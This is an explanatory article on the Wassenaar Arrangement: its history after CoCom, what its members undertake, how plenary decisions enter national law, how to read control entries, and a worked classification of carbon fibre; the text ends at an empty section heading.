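# The Wassenaar Arrangement and export controls on dual-use industrial goods

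## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and what must its members do?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 governments to control exports of conventional arms and of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology made for civilian use that can also serve a military purpose. It is named after the suburb of The Hague where the founding states agreed to it in December 1995, and it has operated from a small secretariat in Vienna since 1996. Its members, known as participating states, include the United States, Japan, India, Russia and every European Union country except Cyprus, but China is not a member.

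The participating states maintain two lists. The Munitions List covers items specially designed for military use, such as tanks, warships and ammunition. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies, or Wassenaar list for short, covers machine tools, electronics, computers, lasers, navigation equipment and many other goods that factories and laboratories buy for civilian use. Governments write both lists into their own laws, which exporters must obey.

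### The basic terms

A thermal camera is a dual-use item because a surveyor can use it to find heat leaking from a house and a soldier can use it to find people in the dark. An export control requires the seller to get the government's permission before such an item leaves the country. Export controls also cover technology, which here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An engineer who emails the production drawings of a controlled camera to a colleague abroad has exported them. Universities therefore have to keep track of the lists of controlled items too. After the UK list changed on 16 December 2025, the University of Manchester's *Changes to Export Control Regulations* (2026) asked researchers to review their own projects and those of their visitors and students.

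Sellers can export items on the list, but they need a licence to do so. A camera maker might apply for one to send ten cameras to a named fire brigade in Brazil. Governments also issue general licences, which cover whole classes of exports. In June 2026, as Baker McKenzie reported in *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* (2026), the British authorities merged two older general licences into one that covers exports of dual-use items to a set of low-risk destinations.

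Because no list can name everything an army might find useful, governments also use catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item based on its end use or end user. For example, an industrial pump that normally needs no licence may need one if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer builds missiles. Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the main EU law on dual-use exports, contains such a control. Some member states go further and require a licence when the exporter merely suspects a use of this kind. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) collects these national rules. The Wassenaar states adopted a common statement on unlisted items in 2003 but left the controls to domestic law.

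### From CoCom to the Arrangement

The Arrangement's predecessor was the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept arms and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. After the Cold War, CoCom's members no longer thought an East-West embargo was the right basis for export controls. According to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed to close the committee. It ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

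No successor to CoCom was ready, so its former members kept using its lists as the basis of their national controls while they negotiated one under the provisional name "New Forum". Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without being members, including Sweden and Switzerland, joined the talks. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia followed in September 1995, so countries that CoCom's embargo had targeted helped found the new body. On 19 December 1995, these 28 states agreed to establish the Arrangement.

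The first plenary broke off in April 1996 because the delegations could not reach consensus on everything. They resumed in July and approved the founding document, the Initial Elements, which sets out the Arrangement's purposes and procedures. By then Argentina, Bulgaria, Romania, South Korea and Ukraine had brought the number of founders to 33. The new lists came into use on 1 November 1996. Nine more countries have joined since, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. India joined most recently, in December 2017, with support from Russia and the United States, according to the Wikipedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

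Under CoCom, a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a proscribed country needed the consent of the others, and a single objection could stop the sale. The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement named no target countries and gave nobody the power to block another member's exports. Under the Initial Elements, members may not aim the Arrangement at any country or bloc, or use it to obstruct genuine civilian trade. The participating states did keep the general aim of working together when a state's behaviour, or the situation in a region, gives them serious concern.

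The membership is a poor match for today's rivalries. Russia is a member and has a full vote on what the lists contain. China is not a member, so it has no vote and no duties under the Arrangement, although its companies are among the buyers the controls affect most. A country that wants to join must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, use the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its national controls, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and run fully effective export controls. Every existing member must then consent, which can take a long time. Chile has been a candidate since 2015, according to the National Law Review (2026).

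### What the participating states undertake

Members' first undertaking is to control every item on both lists, to prevent unauthorised transfers. Russia and Ukraine recorded a reservation in a footnote to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), saying that they regard the list as a reference to help them select dual-use goods for control. France shared this reservation until 2009, when it asked the plenary to remove its name.

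They also undertake to tell one another about certain exports and refusals. For ordinary items on the Wassenaar list, a participating state reports its refusals in aggregate twice a year. Items that matter most to advanced weapons appear on a shorter Sensitive List, and the most critical of those on a Very Sensitive List. A state that refuses a licence for an item on either list must report the refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. It also reports twice a year on the licences it has granted for these items. States report deliveries of major conventional arms separately, every six months.

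These reports cover only buyers outside the Arrangement. Germany may therefore have to report refusing to license a sale to China, but not refusing to license the same sale to Russia, which is a member.

The rule on conflicting decisions shows how far the members moved from CoCom. Suppose that Canada refuses to license the sale of a laser on the Sensitive List to a company in a non-participating state, and that two years later Italy approves an essentially identical sale. The rules allow this, but because Canada's refusal is less than three years old, Italy must notify all the other participating states within 60 days, after it has already issued the licence. Other governments can complain, and having to explain itself may make Italy more careful. It is hard for outsiders to know how often this happens, because participating states treat the information they exchange as confidential diplomatic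 communication.

The last main undertaking is to keep the lists up to date. Technical specialists from the member governments meet in an Experts Group, which prepares changes to the lists, and a General Working Group deals with policy. Both make recommendations to the Plenary, the decision-making body, which normally meets in Vienna each December. Every decision requires consensus, so a single government can block the addition of a new item or the removal of an obsolete one.

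The members can also amend the Initial Elements, though they have rarely done so. Boese reported in *Wassenaar Members Amend Founding Document* that they made the first amendment in December 2001, adding to the Arrangement's purposes the aim of preventing acquisitions by terrorists.

The members' undertakings are political commitments, not treaty obligations, and the Initial Elements provide no court and no penalty for a state that ignores them. The Arrangement harmonises which products a company needs permission to export, but under the Initial Elements the decision to allow or refuse a given export is the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". Two governments can therefore apply the same entry to the same product and the same customer and reach opposite decisions.

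### From a plenary decision to national law

A change to the Wassenaar list does not bind companies until a government enacts it. One example is the entry from the December 2021 plenary on software for designing chips that use gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel through which the current flows. Chipmakers need this structure to make the most advanced generations of chips, known in the trade as 3 nanometres and below. These chips are faster, use less energy and withstand radiation better, which makes them attractive for defence satellites.

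The entry covers only software specially designed for developing chips with such transistors. The software must also be specially designed either to turn an abstract description of a circuit's logic into the geometric layout that a factory can manufacture, or to optimise the circuit's power use or timing. The entry does not cover a general drawing program that an engineer uses for part of the work.

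The United States acted first, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and maintains the Commerce Control List of dual-use items under the department's jurisdiction. *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022) announced the new entry, together with controls on two semiconductor materials and a combustion technology for engines. The rule took effect on 15 August 2022, only about eight months after the plenary. The bureau had singled out these four technologies under a 2018 law on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It implemented the rest of the December 2021 decisions in a second rule, issued on 24 February 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

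In the European Union, the list is Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. The Commission amends it by delegated act, which it adopts after consulting experts from the member states. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission adopted the text in October 2022 and published it on 11 January 2023, according to its *2022 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023). The new list applied from the next day, about 13 months after the plenary. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so Cyprus enforces Wassenaar entries even though it had no say in them.

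Britain was the last to adopt the entry, through the UK Government's *The Export Control (Military and Dual-Use Lists) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023), which a minister signed on 9 March and which took effect on 31 March 2023, more than 15 months after the plenary. The regulations amended an older EU regulation that Britain had kept as domestic law after Brexit. Northern Ireland still follows the current EU regulation, so the new control applied to firms in Belfast from January but to those in Glasgow only from late March. The government produced no impact assessment, saying it foresaw no significant effect on business.

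So for seven months, an American software company needed a licence for certain sales that a competitor in Glasgow could make without one, unless a catch-all control applied. Delays of this size are normal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) appeared in March 2021, 15 months after the meeting, and its *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) followed its meeting by ten months.

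The most recent European update brought the decisions of December 2025 into EU law about eleven months later, only weeks before the next plenary was due. Member states had received working drafts by January and April 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The Commission announced its text on 14 September, and Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update was published on 19 November and entered into force the next day, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the software company AEB.

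These national lists combine the Wassenaar list with those of three other regimes, also informal groups of supplier states: the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear items. For example, the British amendment that brought in the chip-design software also added software for machines that assemble DNA, which the Australia Group covers. In the UK Government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), a code letter beneath each entry taken from a regime identifies its origin, with W for Wassenaar. Annex I likewise combines the four regimes' lists with the Chemical Weapons Convention's. It now also includes some items that EU member states endorsed but the regimes did not unanimously agree on, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821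 for 2025* (2025).

The merger lets companies check a single document. It also obscures differences in membership. The EU itself takes part in the Australia Group and observes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it has no seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement, as a footnote to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) implies. Its member states negotiate there individually, and the Commission then turns the outcome into EU law.

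### The latest plenary

Ambassador Kaifu Atsushi of Japan chaired the 29th plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes mostly technical work. Participating states revised or clarified entries on lasers, including types common in car factories and shipyards, and on imaging sensors, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer consider militarily significant. They also reviewed pending membership applications and updated their advice to companies on internal compliance. The Arrangement publishes the updated lists on its website.

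Governments outside the Arrangement can use those lists freely. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, called them "a public good" in an August 2026 speech to the parties of the Arms Trade Treaty (*General Debate Statement*, 2026). He added that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries.

South Korea took over the chair for 2026. The next plenary, which marks the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, is scheduled for December 2026 in Vienna. No chair's statement from the plenary had been found by 5 December, and in late November the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the December 2025 lists as current.

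## How does the list decide whether a product is controlled?

Once a government has copied the Wassenaar list into its own law, every exporter has to work out whether its products match anything on it, a step called classification. Exporters normally classify their own products before they apply for a licence, and the result depends mainly on what the product is and how well it performs. The buyer matters later, when officials decide on the licence or apply a catch-all control.

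The list has nine categories, and the fifth has two parts. The page counts below come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) and show roughly how much detail each subject needs.

| Category | Subject | Examples | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Special materials and related equipment | Carbon fibre, gas masks, body armour | 21 |
| 2 | Materials processing | Bearings, machine tools | 25 |
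| 3 | Electronics | Chips, signal analysers | 28 |
| 4 | Computers | High-performance computers | 6 |
| 5, Part 1 | Telecommunications | Jamming equipment | 9 |
| 5, Part 2 | Information security | Encryption products | 8 |
| 6 | Sensors and lasers | Sonar, thermal cameras, lasers | 40 |
| 7 | Navigation and avionics | Gyroscopes, accelerometers | 9 |
| 8 | Marine | Submersibles | 7 |
| 9 | Aerospace and propulsion | Gas turbine engines, drones | 14 |

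Each category has the same five groups. Group A covers systems, equipment and components; B covers test, inspection and production equipment; C covers materials; D covers software; and E covers technology.

Carbon fibre shows why the list needs all five groups. If the list covered only the fibre, a country that could not buy any could buy the plant, or the instructions for building one, and make its own. Group C of Category 1 covers the strongest fibres, and group A covers structures made from strong fibres. Group B covers equipment that turns polymer into carbon fibre, winding machines that coordinate three or more axes, and X-ray scanners that find hidden defects in the finished part. Groups D and E cover the related software and technology.

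### Reading an entry number

A control entry is one numbered item on the list, and its number gives its place in this scheme. For example, 1.A.2.b.1 concerns composites, which are materials made of fibres set in a binding substance called the matrix. The first 1 stands for Category 1, the A for equipment and components, and the 2 for the entry on composite structures and laminates. Paragraph b narrows the entry to composites with a metal or carbon matrix, and sub-paragraph 1 narrows it further to those whose carbon fibres exceed two thresholds.

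National lists use other formats for the same number. In the European Union, Britain and the United States, 1.A.2 becomes 1A002. The first digit after the letter usually shows which regime an entry came from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the Missile Technology Control Regime and 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 2 in 1A202 therefore indicates a nuclear concern. Canada writes 1.A.2 as 1-1.A.2 in a Global Affairs Canada guide that also covers goods controlled under Canada's trade agreements, such as softwood lumber and peanut butter.

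When the participating states delete a paragraph, they leave its number in place with a remark such as "Not used since 2015". The numbers after it stay the same, so companies do not have to relabel the products in their databases.

### How governments choose what to list

Participating states are to control dual-use items that are "major or key elements" for the indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains this rule. Negotiators adopted it in 1994, while still looking for a successor to CoCom, and the plenary amended it in 2004 and 2005.

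A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the Munitions List, so an item qualifies by its connection to weapons and other military equipment. A general contribution to a country's wealth or scientific standing is not enough. "Indigenous" refers to what a country could build, run or improve for itself. "Use" includes maintenance, repair and overhaul, so a test rig used to maintain fighter engines could qualify even though it isn't part of the aircraft.

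Governments are also supposed to evaluate the item against four further criteria. One is foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the item outside the participating states. If a Chinese factory sells an equivalent laser, a control may cost German manufacturers sales without keeping the laser from anybody. Another is whether governments can control its export effectively, which is hard when shops sell the item by the million or anyone can download it.

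The states must also be able to specify the item clearly and objectively. An exporter and a customs officer can both check whether carbon fibre meets a minimum stiffness, measured by a named laboratory method, but they could disagree about whether it is "high-grade". The last criterion is whether another regime already controls the item. If one does, the Wassenaar states should normally not list it, unless their concerns differ from the other regime's or they need wider coverage.

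These criteria leave a great deal to negotiation. They have no fixed weights or required score, so a militarily important item can stay on the list even though non-members sell it freely. They also do not include the size of the civilian market. The states decide by consensus in confidential meetings, so an outsider can usually see that an item is on the list but not how the governments applied the criteria to it.

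### The Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List

The test is stricter for the two shorter lists. An item belongs on the Sensitive List if it is a key element "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities and its spread would significantly undermine the Arrangement's objectives. For the Very Sensitive List, it must be "essential" to the most advanced of those capabilities. The participating states set thresholds for both lists case by case, so the ordinary version of a product may be on the main list only, while a better-performing version is also on the Sensitive List.

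Unlike the rule for the main list, the rule for the Sensitive List excludes materials and components in general commercial use. Footnotes allow the states to depart from the stricter criteria in special circumstances. In the December 2022 edition, the Sensitive List takes up eight pages and the Very Sensitive List four, compared with 167 for the nine categories.

Putting an item on the Sensitive List mainly requires governments to report more about it, and changes less for exporters than the name suggests. Guidelines the plenary adopted in 2006 treat sensitive and ordinary items alike for licensing. Governments may cover either kind with a general licence, or with a global licence, which typically lets one named exporter ship unlimited quantities to specified countries or customers. In return, the exporter keeps records of what it shipped, when, how much and to whom. On an older web page,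 *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, the US Commerce Department likewise told American companies that they could export certain sensitive items without an individual licence, but the US government had promised to share as much information as possible on their shipments to non-members.

The participating states have undertaken to exercise "extreme vigilance" over items on the Very Sensitive List, and in 2000 they agreed on best practices for doing so. Under these practices, officials decide on each licence individually. They consult other agencies in their own government and consider whether the quantity and technical level of the goods fit the stated use. For example, they should question an order for fifty high-end sonar units from a company with one survey boat. Officials may visit the customer before deciding, if the customer's country agrees, and they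 may require a promise not to re-export the goods without permission. Afterwards they may ask for proof of delivery or have someone check that the goods are where they should be.

None of this binds the states. The document warns that "best practices" does not necessarily mean common practices, and that not every participating state follows all of them.

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) shows British exporters which list an item is on by extending the code W to WS for sensitive items and WVS for very sensitive ones. If an asterisk follows the code, the exporter has to check the Wassenaar text for details.

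### How an entry draws the line

Most entries name a kind of product and give one or more control parameters, the measurable thresholds that separate the controlled versions from the rest. Whether "and" or "or" joins these parameters matters as much as the numbers.

An entry that covers products "having all of the following" does not apply to a product that misses even one threshold. Entry 1.C.4, for example, covers certain tungsten alloys only if they have a density above 17.5 grams per cubic centimetre, an elastic limit above 880 megapascals, a tensile strength above 1,270 megapascals and an elongation above 8 per cent. Armour-piercing projectiles need a metal that is heavy, strong and ductile, but a balance weight mainly has to be heavy, so a manufacturer can make one from a weaker alloy that the entry does not cover.

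When an entry says "any of the following", by contrast, meeting one condition is enough. Entry 1.C.2 covers nickel alloys made from certain powders if they can either bear a stress of 676 megapascals at 650 °C for at least 10,000 hours or survive at least 10,000 loading cycles at 550 °C and a maximum stress of 1,095 megapascals. An alloy that fails one test still needs a licence if it passes the other. Long entries nest these phrases inside one another, and an exporter who loses track of which conditions each phrase applies to can easily misjudge whether a product is controlled.

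The list also specifies how to measure a product's properties. For the strength and stiffness of fibres, it prescribes Method A of the international standard ISO 10618 or a national equivalent. For a fabric or a braid, the exporter has to use the properties the filaments had before weaving or braiding, so a controlled fibre stays controlled when it is woven into cloth. Words in double quotation marks have fixed meanings, and their definitions take up 23 pages of the December 2022 edition.

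Wassenaar has no agreed definition of "specially designed", although dozens of entries in the list depend on the phrase. Entry 1.A.1, for instance, covers seals and gaskets specially designed for aircraft or aerospace use, if they consist mostly of certain fluorine compounds. Suppose a company develops such a seal for an aircraft fuel line and later sells the same part to makers of chemical pumps. An official who looks at why the company designed the seal may conclude that the entry still covers it. Another, who thinks the phrase means designed exclusively for aircraft, may conclude that it doesn't.

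The United States tried to settle such arguments with a definition that took effect in October 2013. It first includes parts and accessories for use in or with a listed item, then excludes ordinary fasteners, washers and springs, along with parts equivalent to those in certain less strictly controlled products already in production. Other governments do not have to follow it, so the phrase still has no common definition and can be read in many ways. *Revising export control lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators and foreign governments always interpret the lists in several ways.

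The list does, by contrast, define "required". The term applies to technology and limits the control to the portion that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In a factory that makes a controlled carbon fibre, the furnace temperatures and fibre tension that push the stiffness over the threshold are required technology, but the instructions for the packing line are not, even though the factory needs them to ship the fibre.

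Finally, many entries have notes that exempt particular civilian products. Entry 1.A.5 covers some kinds of body armour but exempts armour that users take with them for their own protection, so a journalist can travel abroad with a vest that a dealer would need a licence to ship.

Exemptions can be narrower than they look. Entry 1.A.4 covers gas masks that protect against chemical weapons and exempts safety equipment limited by design to the hazards of mining, farming, medicine and other civil industries. But a technical note keeps a mask under control if it has passed national tests against chemical warfare agents or the harmless substitutes that laboratories use. So a manufacturer has to check what the mask can stop, even if its customers are miners.

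The participating states also anticipated that exporters might relabel goods to avoid controls. Entries for metals cover raw forms such as ingots and half-worked forms such as sheets and tubes. A note states that exporters should not defeat the control by passing these off as finished products, so an ingot of a controlled alloy still needs a licence if it is relabelled.

### Technology and software

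Two general notes at the front of the list apply across the categories. One of them, the General Technology Note, covers technology required for the development, production or use of a listed item. This coverage is subject to the provisions in each category, so an exporter still has to find the relevant entry in group E.

Together, the three activities cover most of a product's life. In the UK list's definitions, "development" runs from design research to prototypes and pilot production, "production" includes inspection and quality assurance, and "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. The information can be a blueprint, a formula, an algorithm, a table of settings or a manual.

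Controlled technology stays controlled even when someone uses it to make an uncontrolled product. If a company uses the furnace settings for its controlled fibre to make a cheaper fibre for golf clubs, it still needs a licence to send those settings abroad. Otherwise anyone could export the know-how without a licence by naming a harmless product it can also be used to make.

The note then exempts four kinds of information:

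- the minimum that a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is not controlled or whose export the government has authorised;
- technology in the public domain;
- basic scientific research;
- the minimum information necessary for a patent application.

Under the exemption for installation and repair, a company licensed to sell a machine can normally include the manual without applying for another licence. The exemption does not cover drawings from which the customer could build a second machine. A few entries override it. One of them controls technology for repairing controlled composite structures, because a person who can repair such a structure properly has learned a lot about making one.

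Information is in the public domain when its owner has made it available without restricting further sharing. Copyright alone is not a restriction, so a published textbook qualifies. An unpublished process recipe does not qualify just because its author hopes to publish it. US law, however, has a separate, broader exemption for fundamental research intended for publication.

Basic scientific research means work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena, without a specific practical aim. A physicist who studies why carbon layers slide over one another is probably doing basic research, while a colleague who is trying to make a sponsor's fibre 10 per cent stiffer probably is not. Much university engineering lies between these two, and the note has no test for it. The exemption also covers only information, so a university needs a licence to send a controlled laser to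 a partner abroad, however basic the experiment is.

The General Software Note has different exemptions, which reflect how hard it is to control something anyone can buy. Software is exempt if shops or websites sell it from stock without restriction and users can install it without substantial further support from the supplier. A simulation program sold online would therefore not qualify if customers needed the supplier's engineers on site for a month to set it up.

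Software in the public domain is also exempt. Another exemption covers the minimum object code, the machine-readable form of a program, that a customer needs to install, run, maintain or repair an item whose export has been authorised. It does not cover the human-readable source code. Neither the retail exemption nor the object code exemption applies to encryption software, which has its own rules in Category 5.

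In the EU's version of the list, as reproduced by EU Monitor, the general software note overrides group D of Categories 1 to 9. A program that matches an entry in that group may still be exempt, so an exporter should read the note before applying for a licence.

### A worked example: carbon fibre

Whether a product is controlled depends on the list in force in the exporter's country on the day of export, which may lag behind the newest Wassenaar edition, WA-LIST (25) 1 Corr. The EU list of November 2025 was still based on the Wassenaar edition of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), and German exporters had to use that EU list until 20 November 2026. In Britain, ministers laid regulations with the December 2025 changes before Parliament on 3 November 2026 and planned to bring them into force on 1 December, according to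 the official notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The thresholds in this example are those of the December 2022 edition, and an exporter should confirm them in the law that applies. Suppose that a manufacturer makes a carbon fibre with these properties on its data sheet:

- a tensile modulus, or stiffness, of 230 gigapascals;
- a tensile strength of 4.9 gigapascals;
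- a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre.

Aircraft and missile designers want materials that are stiff and strong for their weight, so the list sets thresholds for specific modulus and specific tensile strength. The manufacturer calculates these by dividing the fibre's modulus and tensile strength by the weight of a cubic metre of fibre. A cubic metre of this fibre has a mass of 1,800 kilograms, so it weighs about 17,650 newtons.

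Specific modulus = 230,000,000,000 ÷ 17,650 ≈ 13.0 million metres

Specific tensile strength = 4,900,000,000 ÷ 17,650 ≈ 278,000 metres

The results are in metres because dividing newtons per square metre by newtons per cubic metre gives a length. For strength, this is the length at which a strand of the fibre hanging straight down would break under its own weight, about 278 kilometres.

The manufacturer can now compare the fibre with three entries.

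| Entry | What it covers | Specific modulus must exceed | Specific strength must exceed | Result for this fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.C.10.b | The carbon fibre itself | 14.65 million m | 268,200 m | Not covered: modulus too low |
| 1.C.10.e | Carbon fibre soaked in certain resins | 10.15 million m | 177,000 m | Meets both thresholds, so the resin decides |
| 1.A.2.b.1 | Structures with a metal or carbon matrix | 10.15 million m | 177,000 m | Meets both thresholds |

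Entry 1.C.10.b covers a carbon fibre only if its specific tensile strength and specific modulus (strength and stiffness relative to weight) both exceed their thresholds. The bare fibre exceeds the strength threshold but not the modulus threshold, so this entry does not cover it. At the same density, it would need a modulus of about 259 gigapascals to be covered, roughly an eighth more than it has.

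The thresholds are lower for composite structures with a metal or carbon matrix, and the fibre exceeds both. If the manufacturer sets it in carbon to make a heat-resistant block, entry 1.A.2.b.1 covers the block even though no Wassenaar entry covered the fibre itself. The list does not include reasons, but a likely one is that carbon reinforced with carbon fibre keeps its strength at temperatures that would destroy a plastic. Missile builders use it for nose tips and rocket nozzles, and airlines use it in brake discs.

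Most carbon-fibre products on sale have a plastic matrix, usually epoxy resin, so the relevant paragraph is 1.A.2.a, which covers composites with an organic matrix, rather than paragraph b. Carbon-fibre structures usually come under 1.A.2.a because they are made from prepregs, which are sheets or tapes of fibre that a supplier has already soaked in resin. If entry 1.C.10.e covers the prepreg, 1.A.2.a covers structures made from it.

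The example fibre meets both thresholds for prepregs, but the entry also requires one of three kinds of resin. The first is a resin named elsewhere in the list, such as a bismaleimide, which tolerates heat better than ordinary epoxy. The second is a phenolic resin with a glass transition temperature, the point at which the cured resin begins to soften, of at least 180 °C. The third is any other resin with a glass transition temperature of at least 232 °C.

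Epoxies for bicycles and tennis rackets generally soften well below 232 °C. The entry therefore does not cover a bicycle tube made from this fibre and such an epoxy, and its maker does not need an exemption. The entry does cover the same tube if it is made with a bismaleimide resin.

If the maker does use bismaleimide, the product may still be exempt. Entry 1.A.2 exempts semi-finished items that are specially designed for purely civilian applications in sporting goods, the automotive industry, the machine tool industry or medicine. An unfinished bicycle tube, a moulded blank for a car roof and a half-made shell for an artificial leg can all qualify. Another note exempts finished items that are specially designed for a specific application, so the completed bicycle frame is also exempt. That note is not limited to civilian uses, but a finished missile casing is still controlled because other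 entries cover missile parts.

A flat sheet of the same laminate needs a licence even if the maker sells it to a bicycle company, because nothing about the sheet is specially designed for bicycles and the buyer could cut it into parts for a drone. A roll of the prepreg also needs a licence, since the exemption for sporting, automotive and medical goods is in 1.A.2 and 1.C.10 has no equivalent. A company can therefore need a licence to send material to its own bicycle factory abroad but not to export the bicycles.

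Some smaller exemptions depend on the product's size. Patches of carbon fibre in epoxy for repairing civil aircraft are exempt if they are no larger than one square metre, no longer than 2.5 metres and more than 15 millimetres wide. Entry 1.A.2.b.1 also excludes carbon fibre mechanically chopped into pieces of 25 millimetres or less, because pieces that short cannot carry a load along the length of a structure.

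**The other regimes.** The Wassenaar entries do not cover the bare fibre, but national lists also include an entry for carbon fibre from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1C210 in the European numbering. The fibre is listed because builders of gas centrifuges for enriching uranium use strong, light fibre in the rotors. The entry covers carbon fibre with a specific modulus of at least 12.7 million metres or a specific tensile strength of at least 235,000 metres. This fibre meets both thresholds, so a German manufacturer that checked only the Wassenaar entries would miss that it needs a licence to export it. A related entry, 1A202, covers composite tubes made from such fibre with an inside diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres.

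## Why does the list cover so much civilian industry, and how much is it?

A company that makes bicycle tubes has to check some of the same control entries as a company that makes missile casings, and firms in many other civilian industries are in a similar position. The EU's merged list has more than 1,800 items in ten categories, nine from Wassenaar and one for nuclear goods, according to the European Commission's annual report on dual-use exports, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). The coverage is this broad partly because of how governments choose and word the entries, and partly because of how armed forces equip themselves.

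### Military usefulness counts, whatever the maker intended

Participating states list an item because of what armed forces could do with it, so a product can qualify even if its designers never considered military use. National lists include an unusually explicit example from the Australia Group, the entry for isolators, which are sealed cabinets in which laboratory staff can safely handle dangerous microbes. In 2021 the EU adopted a note under which the entry covers any isolator with the listed features "regardless of its intended use and its designation", according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2022). A drug company therefore cannot avoid the control by calling its isolator a pharmacy cabinet. The only medical exception is for isolators specially designed for nursing or transporting infected patients.

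Some of Wassenaar's own exemptions have moved in the same direction. Its December 2000 list exempted all lathes specially designed for making contact lenses. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2010) limited the exemption to lathes that accept only ophthalmic software for their cutting instructions and cannot hold a workpiece by suction. A lathe precise enough for contact lenses could probably also shape small optics for a missile's seeker. The newer wording bases the exemption on limits to what the machine can do, which an official can check.

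### Machines and materials as well as finished goods

Governments also control the means of making military equipment, which factories use for civilian goods too. Entry 2.B.4, for example, covers hot isostatic presses. These heat a metal part in a sealed vessel while gas squeezes it from all sides, which closes tiny pores in the metal. Manufacturers use them for hip implants and power-station turbines, as well as parts of jet engines and missiles.

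The entry covers a press with a heated chamber at least 406 millimetres wide if the press can exceed 207 megapascals (about 2,000 times atmospheric pressure), can exceed 1,500 °C, or has a facility for soaking parts in hydrocarbons and removing the gases this produces, a step in making carbon reinforced with carbon fibre. Codes in the UK Government's list of December 2025 show that the missile and nuclear regimes also control such presses.

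The list also covers measuring equipment, because a factory needs to check precise parts as well as cut them. A coordinate measuring machine touches or scans a part at many points and compares its shape with the design. Entry 2.B.6 covers computer-controlled machines whose largest permissible error, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), is no more than 1.7 + L/1,000, where L is the measured length in millimetres. For a part half a metre long, the limit is 1.7 + 0.5 = 2.2 micrometres. Car factories use machines of this kind to check engine parts.

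The list also covers materials that civilian industry uses. In the 2010 edition, entry 1.C.11 covers boron powder that is at least 85 per cent pure and has particles no larger than 60 micrometres. Rocket makers can burn fine boron as fuel, and car airbag makers use boron in igniters.

### Know-how that serves many products

Controlled technology stays controlled whatever a factory makes with it, and some entries in group E cover a process without requiring any listed product. Entry 2.E.3.f, for instance, covers technology for putting certain protective coatings on certain materials. A table in the list shows which combinations of process, base material and coating it covers.

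One combination in the table is a coating of aluminium compounds inside the narrow passages of parts made from superalloys, metals that stay strong at very high temperatures. Turbine blades have such passages so that air can cool them from within. The entry doesn't distinguish between a fighter's engine and a power station's turbine, so an engineer who sends the coating recipe to a civilian turbine plant abroad may need a licence. The table covers depositing silicides from a chemical vapour onto carbon reinforced with carbon fibre, but not onto cemented tungsten carbide.

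The list also exempts some machine-tool software. Entry 2.D.1 covers software specially designed to develop, produce or run the listed machines, but a note excludes programs that generate the cutting instructions for particular parts. Without the note, a workshop might need a licence to export the software it uses to program a job on a machine its customer already owns.

### Armed forces buy what civilian markets developed

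Manufacturers improved the batteries, cameras and controls of small drones for hobbyists and film crews, and armies then bought the same models for reconnaissance and for dropping grenades. For most of the Cold War, governments could assume that much advanced technology moved in the opposite direction, from military laboratories to shops. Entry 9.A.12 covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some with shorter endurance that can fly in strong gusts, so it includes many that surveyors and farmers use.

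Metal 3D printing is a more recent case. Factories use it to make medical implants and lightweight brackets for aircraft, and arms makers can use it for engine and missile parts. The British list now has an entry, 2B510, for metal printers that work in a vacuum or inert gas, monitor the metal as it melts, and automatically correct the build during printing. The entry carries no code for Wassenaar or any other export control regime.

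Governments also learn which civilian products have military value by seeing what armies use. The European Commission reported that the EU tightened its restrictions on dual-use exports to Russia in 2024, partly because of information from the battlefield in Ukraine. But these sanctions apply only to Russia and add nothing to the Wassenaar list.

### Thresholds change slowly

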